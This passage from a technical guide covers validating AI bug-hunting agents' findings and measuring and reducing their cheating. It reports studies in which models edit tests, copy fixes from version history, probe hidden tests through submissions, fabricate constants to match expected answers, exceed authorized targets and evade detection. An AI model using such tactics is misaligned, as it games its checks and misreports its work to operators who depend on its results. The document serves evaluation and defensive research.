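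The operator should withhold part of the set from whoever adjusts the validator, and rerun the test after changing the judge's model or moving to a very different codebase. Baxevanis cites Stanislav Fort's observation that a model can recover a full exploit chain in one codebase and fail at basic data-flow tracing in another.

### Base rates, repeated tries and small samples

A low false-acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted findings are real. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real, and the validator accepts 80% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones:

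```
real findings accepted:    50 × 0.80 = 40
false findings accepted:  950 × 0.02 = 19
share that are real:      40 / 59    = 68%
```

Almost a third of the accepted findings are false, because the false candidates outnumber the real ones by 19 to 1. The same validator looks much better or worse when the number of real candidates changes:

| Real candidates in 1,000 | Real ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of acceptances that are real |
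|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 91% |
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 98% |

A validator with a good record on buggy code may therefore be less reliable when it confirms bugs in a mature, heavily audited program. For the same reason, CVE-Genie's 50 correct acceptances out of 50 don't carry over to a search for unknown bugs. Every CVE it tried was a known vulnerability, whereas most of a bug hunter's candidates may be false.

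Repeated submission raises the risk further. If a false claim has a 1% chance of acceptance on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

```
1 - 0.99^100 = 0.63
```

or 63%.

In practice, an agent's attempts are seldom independent. A scripted validator usually returns the same verdict on the same PoC, so resubmitting an unchanged file gains nothing, but a model judge may return a different verdict. An agent that is told why each attempt was rejected can also improve its chances on the next one, whether or not the bug is real.

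A limit on submissions per claim helps in all these cases. The operator can also require an accepted PoC to pass a second time. If the first acceptance happened by chance, the second test cuts the risk per try from 1% to 0.01%, and the risk over 100 tries to about 1%. A second test doesn't help if the PoC exploits a lasting weakness in the validator, because the PoC will pass both times. The record of an accepted finding should state how many rejected attempts came before it.

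None of RECEIPT's 30 confirmed findings on current applications was a false positive. If a share *p* of such findings were false, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be (1 - *p*)^30. That chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the result rules out only error shares above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking 299 findings and finding no false ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a test with known fakes. A validator that rejects all 30 of them could still have a false-acceptance rate of 9.5%. At that rate, it would accept about 90 false findings from the 1,000 candidates above, along with the 40 real ones.

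### Repairing a validator before an agent exploits it

A set of known fakes contains only tricks that someone has already seen. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a way to search for new ones. The study concerns programs that grade coding tasks. Like a validator, a grader has to pass real results and reject fakes.

The method starts by moving the grader into a separate environment, which receives only the files that the task asks the agent to produce. One model then tries to earn full marks without doing the task, and another repairs the grader when it succeeds. A repair takes effect only if it passes a review, if known legitimate solutions still pass, and if a model that hasn't seen the grader can still solve the task honestly. The cycle then starts again with the repaired grader. The table shows how often the graders for 102 tasks from Terminal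 Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, accepted attempts by Claude Opus 5:

| Attempts | Original graders | After isolation | After isolation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without sight of the grader | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks by a model that can read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation alone more than halved the success of attackers that couldn't see the grader, but made almost no difference against those that could. An operator should therefore keep a validator's rules out of the agent's reach, but can't count on them remaining secret. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than the attacker, made the repairs, so an operator may not need the strongest model to find many of the weaknesses.

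The attacker had three tries at each task. If each try had an independent 12.1% chance of success, the attacker would have beaten about 32% of the repaired graders at least once, but it beat only 17.6%. Its successes were concentrated on a few weak graders. An average rate can hide such weak spots, which in a validator might be one type of bug or one kind of evidence.

Without the checks on each repair, the graders accepted only 71.2% of honest attempts. One proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a new one that produced an extra file it needed. The fresh attempt at the task exposed the mistake. Replaying old PoCs is therefore not enough to measure a validator's false rejections, because the next real bug may need a different kind of proof.

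*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how badly this can go. Zhong and colleagues repaired the grader for KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, and saved time by checking each repair against a single reference solution. The final grader rejected all the test attacks, but also all the honest solutions. The repairs had blocked the standard way of submitting such a program, and nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use it. After Zhong and colleagues had a model relax the excessive checks, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still rejected all the attacks.

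On Terminal Bench, where a model tried each task honestly after every repair, the same method cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate in attacks without hints from 39% to 17%. But some of the repaired graders had become too narrow, and the share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

### Auditing what the validator has already accepted

An operator can also check the record of accepted findings for weaknesses. Luo and colleagues checked 3,810 passing runs from 29 model-benchmark combinations in this way. They separated passes that were merely unearned, for instance because the grader missed an error, from violations, where the record showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation.

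On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, so these figures don't measure how inclined each one is to cheat. A model that stops cheating may fail the task and so drop out of the count, but this explains only a small part of the drop for Fable 5.1, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the share still fell from 67% to 11%. An operator who changes models can't assume that the rate of false confirmations will stay the same or move in a predictable direction.

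Most violations exploited a few recurring weaknesses, mainly access to information that should have been off limits. Luo and colleagues repaired three cases and found that blocking the recorded route could leave the same information reachable through another route. So they replayed the old exploit against each patch, let agents attempt the task again, and audited any new passes by the original standard. No attempt bypassed the final patches, and every new pass was legitimate.

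Three cases are too few to show how often such repairs hold, but the procedure still suits a validator that has accepted a tampered finding. After closing the gap, the operator resubmits that finding, has an agent try the same target again, and has someone check whatever the validator accepts next.

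## Reducing false confirmations through instructions, incentives and training

Producing false confirmations wastes time and money even when a validator rejects all of them, so they are worth reducing. The right remedy depends on the cause, and the evidence is much stronger for some proposed causes than for others.

### Which causes have experimental support

Much of the controlled evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. One version changes a single test to expect a wrong value, such as 3 when the right answer is 2. The other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The agents could edit the tests but were told to leave them unchanged and put the specification first, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. An agent told to prove an overflow in `read_record`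 faces the same kind of task.

GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025, cheated on 76% of the large-project repairs with one wrong test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short algorithm problems with one wrong test.

These results show that models will cheat on tasks that cannot be done as stated, and Koyalwar's web-hacking agents interfered with the test equipment most often when a target had no solution. But models also cheat on tasks that can be done, since most of the suspicious passes that Zhong and colleagues read on the unaltered tasks were cheats. Difficulty doesn't explain the behaviour, because the models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy.

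There is good evidence that *pressure to return a result* leads some models to cheat. In the main experiment, agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, even if they had noticed that the tests were wrong. When they could instead end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents were also given a new instruction about when to ask for help, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the option itself.

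*Feedback from the checker* had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on the contradictory repairs from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

*Training that rewards passing a check* can produce the behaviour in a model trained for an experiment, as it did in the model that learned to call a ready-made helper function in Dafny tasks and got full reward for it. Zhong and colleagues also cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models in simple environments that were easy to game. The models then gamed more complex environments, and sometimes modified their own reward function and avoided detection. The link is plausible for commercial models, but it remains a conjecture because outsiders can't trace a deleted length check back to a particular reward in training.

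An agent that can see how it will be scored may also cheat more. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of o3 that found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. The auditors suggested that one possible reason for the gap is that o3 could see the scoring function on the first benchmark, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Rates in current models

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that cheating made one of its main measurements almost meaningless. The measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, the result depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

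| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks without any data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes prompts and task wording also affect such rates. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

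Similarly, when an operator compares bug-hunting agents by their number of confirmed findings, the agent that cheats most may rank first unless the operator counts only findings that pass independent re-execution.

Newer models do better on some tests. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and was informed by an incident the company already knew about, so Astra's result may not extend to other kinds of cheating. METR had also warned in June that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

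Luo and colleagues found a similar drop between the same two models on SWE-Bench Pro. It came mostly from one kind of violation, in which the agent finds the official fix in the project's version history. Across five benchmarks, such violations fell from 84 to 1. They don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the version history and the network may not have been equally accessible to both models.

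Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, measured how much such access raised models' scores by running them under standard and strict conditions. Claude Opus 4.8's score on a set of coding tasks fell from 91% to 82% under the strict conditions. The gap was generally larger for newer models, though OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same increase.

These rates don't apply directly to searches for unknown bugs, which have no published fix to copy. They are more relevant to agents that reproduce known CVEs, because those agents may be able to find a public PoC or patch online.

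Agents may also put effort into the scorer itself. In a cyber evaluation, agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Prohibitions in the prompt

In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a group of agents to turn public vulnerability reports into tested benchmark cases. One agent, the exploiter, had to reproduce each bug and put the working commands into a script. The researchers prompted it to complete only the script's `repro()` function and not to change the rest of the script or a file that records the target's revision.

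An instruction to edit only the function is a request, not a restriction. The agent needs write access to the script to complete the function, and nothing in the prompt can stop it from editing other lines. Leaving the function open is also risky because its output must match the sanitizer error in the bug report, which the agent already has.

Every prompt in ImpossibleBench's main comparison of wordings included such a request, "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS." On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, modifying the tests still accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

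Besides making the request, Lee and colleagues later used scripts to check that each SEC-bench PoC caused a sanitizer error on the original code and none on the patched code, and two of the researchers inspected the reports and patches. In the benchmark's own PoC task, the agent supplies an input file under the name the script expects, which is a much easier format to enforce. An operator who needs commands from the agent can accept just the text of the function and insert it into a clean copy of the script. The function is still a program, so it needs the same restrictions as any other PoC script.

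Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and reverted any changes to them before scoring. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Completely hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

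### How much the wording matters

The wording of a prompt can still make a large difference. The strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench instructed the model to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the specification, and not to shape its code to pass them. This prompt caused no statistically significant drop in performance on the unaltered problems.

*Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates with and without a prompt that discourages hacking. The last four rows below come from this digest, and the rest come from Zhong and colleagues.

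| Change | Impossible task and model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short algorithm problems, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Short algorithm problems, o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Large-project repairs, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Large-project repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a person | Large-project repairs, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
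| Option to ask for a person | Large-project repairs, o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | On-screen computer tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | On-screen computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

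The same kind of instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made only a modest difference in large projects, which are closer to a bug hunt. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the on-screen tasks with the anti-hacking prompt, although that may be chance. An operator can't assume a prompt that worked for one model or task will work for another.

Baxevanis advises operators to tell agents what matters, such as the property under test and the standard for a real finding, and to avoid long numbered procedures. In his experience, agents given an overly detailed script keep following it after the steps stop making sense. He cites a study of instruction files in code repositories, in which extra requirements lowered task success and raised costs by more than 20%. That study supports shorter instructions, but success and cost aren't measures of honesty, and Baxevanis doesn't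 give a rate of false confirmations under either approach.

SEC-bench's exploiter prompt has no step for a bug that can't be reproduced. If the PoC doesn't work, the seventh and last step is to try other approaches and repeat the earlier steps. A coordinating agent stops the process after a maximum number of rounds, but under its own instructions the exploiter can finish only by succeeding.

For `read_record`, an operator could write this instead:

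```
Report an overflow only if the unmodified target overflows.
If you cannot show one, report "not confirmed" and what you tried.
A careful "not confirmed" is a completed task.
```

The strict ImpossibleBench prompt has a similar form. It is longer than the alternatives, but most of the extra text covers what the model should do when its instructions conflict.

### Other ways to finish a task

The most useful line in that prompt is probably the one that allows "not confirmed". The strict prompt had already told GPT-5 to stop and explain faulty tests, yet it cheated on 54% of the contradictory repairs until it could also end the run. A bug-hunting agent needs an equivalent, and the submission form is a good place for it:

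```
outcome:   not confirmed
claim:     overflow in read_record
tried:     files of 0, 64, 65 and 100 bytes
observed:  returns -1 above 64 bytes, no sanitizer report
blocked:   no
```

An agent could use this outcome to avoid work. Zhong and colleagues found only a relatively small loss on the unaltered tasks when agents could ask for a person, but the agents studied by Smyth and colleagues often falsely claimed to have done complete reviews. So the operator should compare the `tried` field with the tool-call record, as it should for a claimed crash.

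Baxevanis counts a thorough search that finds nothing as a real result. Cloudflare's system, by contrast, marks a search with no findings as "shallow" and immediately queues a new one, because a hunt that ends suspiciously fast usually means that a dependency has crashed. The company also tunes its searching agents to over-report small flaws that might be part of a larger attack. Both choices make sense for coverage, but they send more weak candidates to the validator. If an operator repeats an empty search, it is probably better not to tell the new agent that the last one failed, since that could suggest there must be something to find.

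Sometimes an agent can't confirm a bug because it lacks a tool. If it needs a FreeBSD machine and has only Linux, it can give up, simulate the missing part or claim more than it has tested. Cloudflare's wishlist lets it request the machine instead and leave the task to be re-run later. The wishlist has 25,472 entries, more than the number of raw candidates from the same pipeline, and Cloudflare describes the wishlist as the most-used tool in the system.

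Heavy use of the list doesn't show that it reduces false confirmations, and Cloudflare doesn't report its effect separately. Requests also need some review, because an agent that gets an older library or a debug build it asked for is no longer testing the original target. Another coding agent can fulfill some requests by rebuilding the container, which is convenient when searching for bugs but risky when validating them.

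Cloudflare's requirement to name an attacker and a boundary takes effect earlier. The order of the output fields makes the agent name an attacker before it describes the bug. For `read_footer`, the agent might name someone who can supply a file but shouldn't be able to write to the program's memory.

The format can ensure that the field is filled in, but the answer may still be false, so the validator still has to run the PoC with only the stated attacker's rights. Cloudflare doesn't report a separate measurement for this requirement either.

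### What to tell the agent after a rejection

Feedback helps an honest agent, as it probably did in RECEIPT. For example, an agent that learns its PoC failed because the login had expired can quickly fix it.

The same channel can reveal how the checker works. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant to make its calculation produce them. The grader accepted the result. In the grader-hardening study described earlier, attackers succeeded far more often when they could read the grader.

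A sensible compromise is to tell the agent what the target did, and keep back how the validator judged it. These are three possible replies to the 100-byte file for `read_record`:

| Reply | Use to an honest agent | What it reveals about the validator |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | Very little | Only the verdict |
| "The function returned -1 and there was no sanitizer report" | Shows that the length check worked | Little that a run on a clean copy wouldn't show |
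| "No line in `run.log` matched the required pattern" | Very little | Where the validator looks, and that it searches for a pattern |

The second reply is the best of the three. An agent could have learned nearly everything in it by running the PoC on an unmodified copy of the target, so the operator can also provide such a copy for practice and keep the final run separate. Bugs with less obvious effects are harder to handle, because even a description of the target's behaviour may help the agent guess which behaviour the validator measures.

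The same distinction applies when Cloudflare uses validation failures to rewrite the prompts for later searches. Giving the next agent a fact about the code, such as "The caller already limits the length", may save it some work. Describing the test that the last PoC failed may instead help the agent get past that test.

Whatever the feedback, the operator still needs a limit on submissions for each claim, because small chances of acceptance add up over many tries.

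### Changing the training

Developers can remove some of the incentive to take shortcuts during training. According to Luo and colleagues, the developers of MiMo-V2.6 use a dedicated agent to look for leaks in their training environments, then tighten access and search again. DeepSeek found that models in training sought answers through unintended paths, so it restricted file and network access. If a shortcut doesn't work during training, the model receives no reward for taking it. Luo and colleagues don't report how much either measure changed the finished models' behaviour.

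METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to hide them. This keeps cheating easier to detect but doesn't necessarily make it rarer. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra can't isolate the effect of any one measure, because the models may differ in many ways.

If an operator trains a model on its own accepted findings and the validator has accepted a tampered PoC, training will reinforce the tampering along with the genuine bug-hunting. A person should therefore audit a sample of the accepted findings before they become training data. If a gap in the validator is discovered later, the operator should remove every finding that used it.

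### Testing a change before relying on it

Most operators can't retrain the model, but they can measure whether a new prompt or submission form helps. They can adapt the method in ImpossibleBench by asking the agent to prove bugs that don't exist, such as an overflow in `read_record` or a known CVE on a version with a complete fix, and counting how often it reports success. Submitting known fakes is a separate test that measures the validator rather than the agent.

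The set also needs some real bugs, because a prompt that makes the agent always answer "not confirmed" would score perfectly on the impossible tasks but never confirm a real bug.

It also has to be fairly large. Suppose the agent falsely confirms 20 of 50 impossible claims under the old prompt and 10 of a different 50 under the new one. The rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the uncertainty is wide:

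```
standard error = sqrt(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50)
               = about 0.09
95% interval   = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.09
               = about 2 to 38 percentage points
```

The true improvement could be very large or almost too small to matter. Testing both prompts on the same claims usually gives a more precise comparison, because differences in difficulty then affect both rates equally.

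Some of the "impossible" claims may turn out to be true. Zhong and colleagues checked for such errors by running the original solution and an empty one against their altered repair tests. They removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong test because at least one of these solutions passed. In a bug hunt, the operator should re-run every PoC that the agent submits for an impossible claim. An incomplete patch may have left a real bug, and the agent should get credit if it found one.
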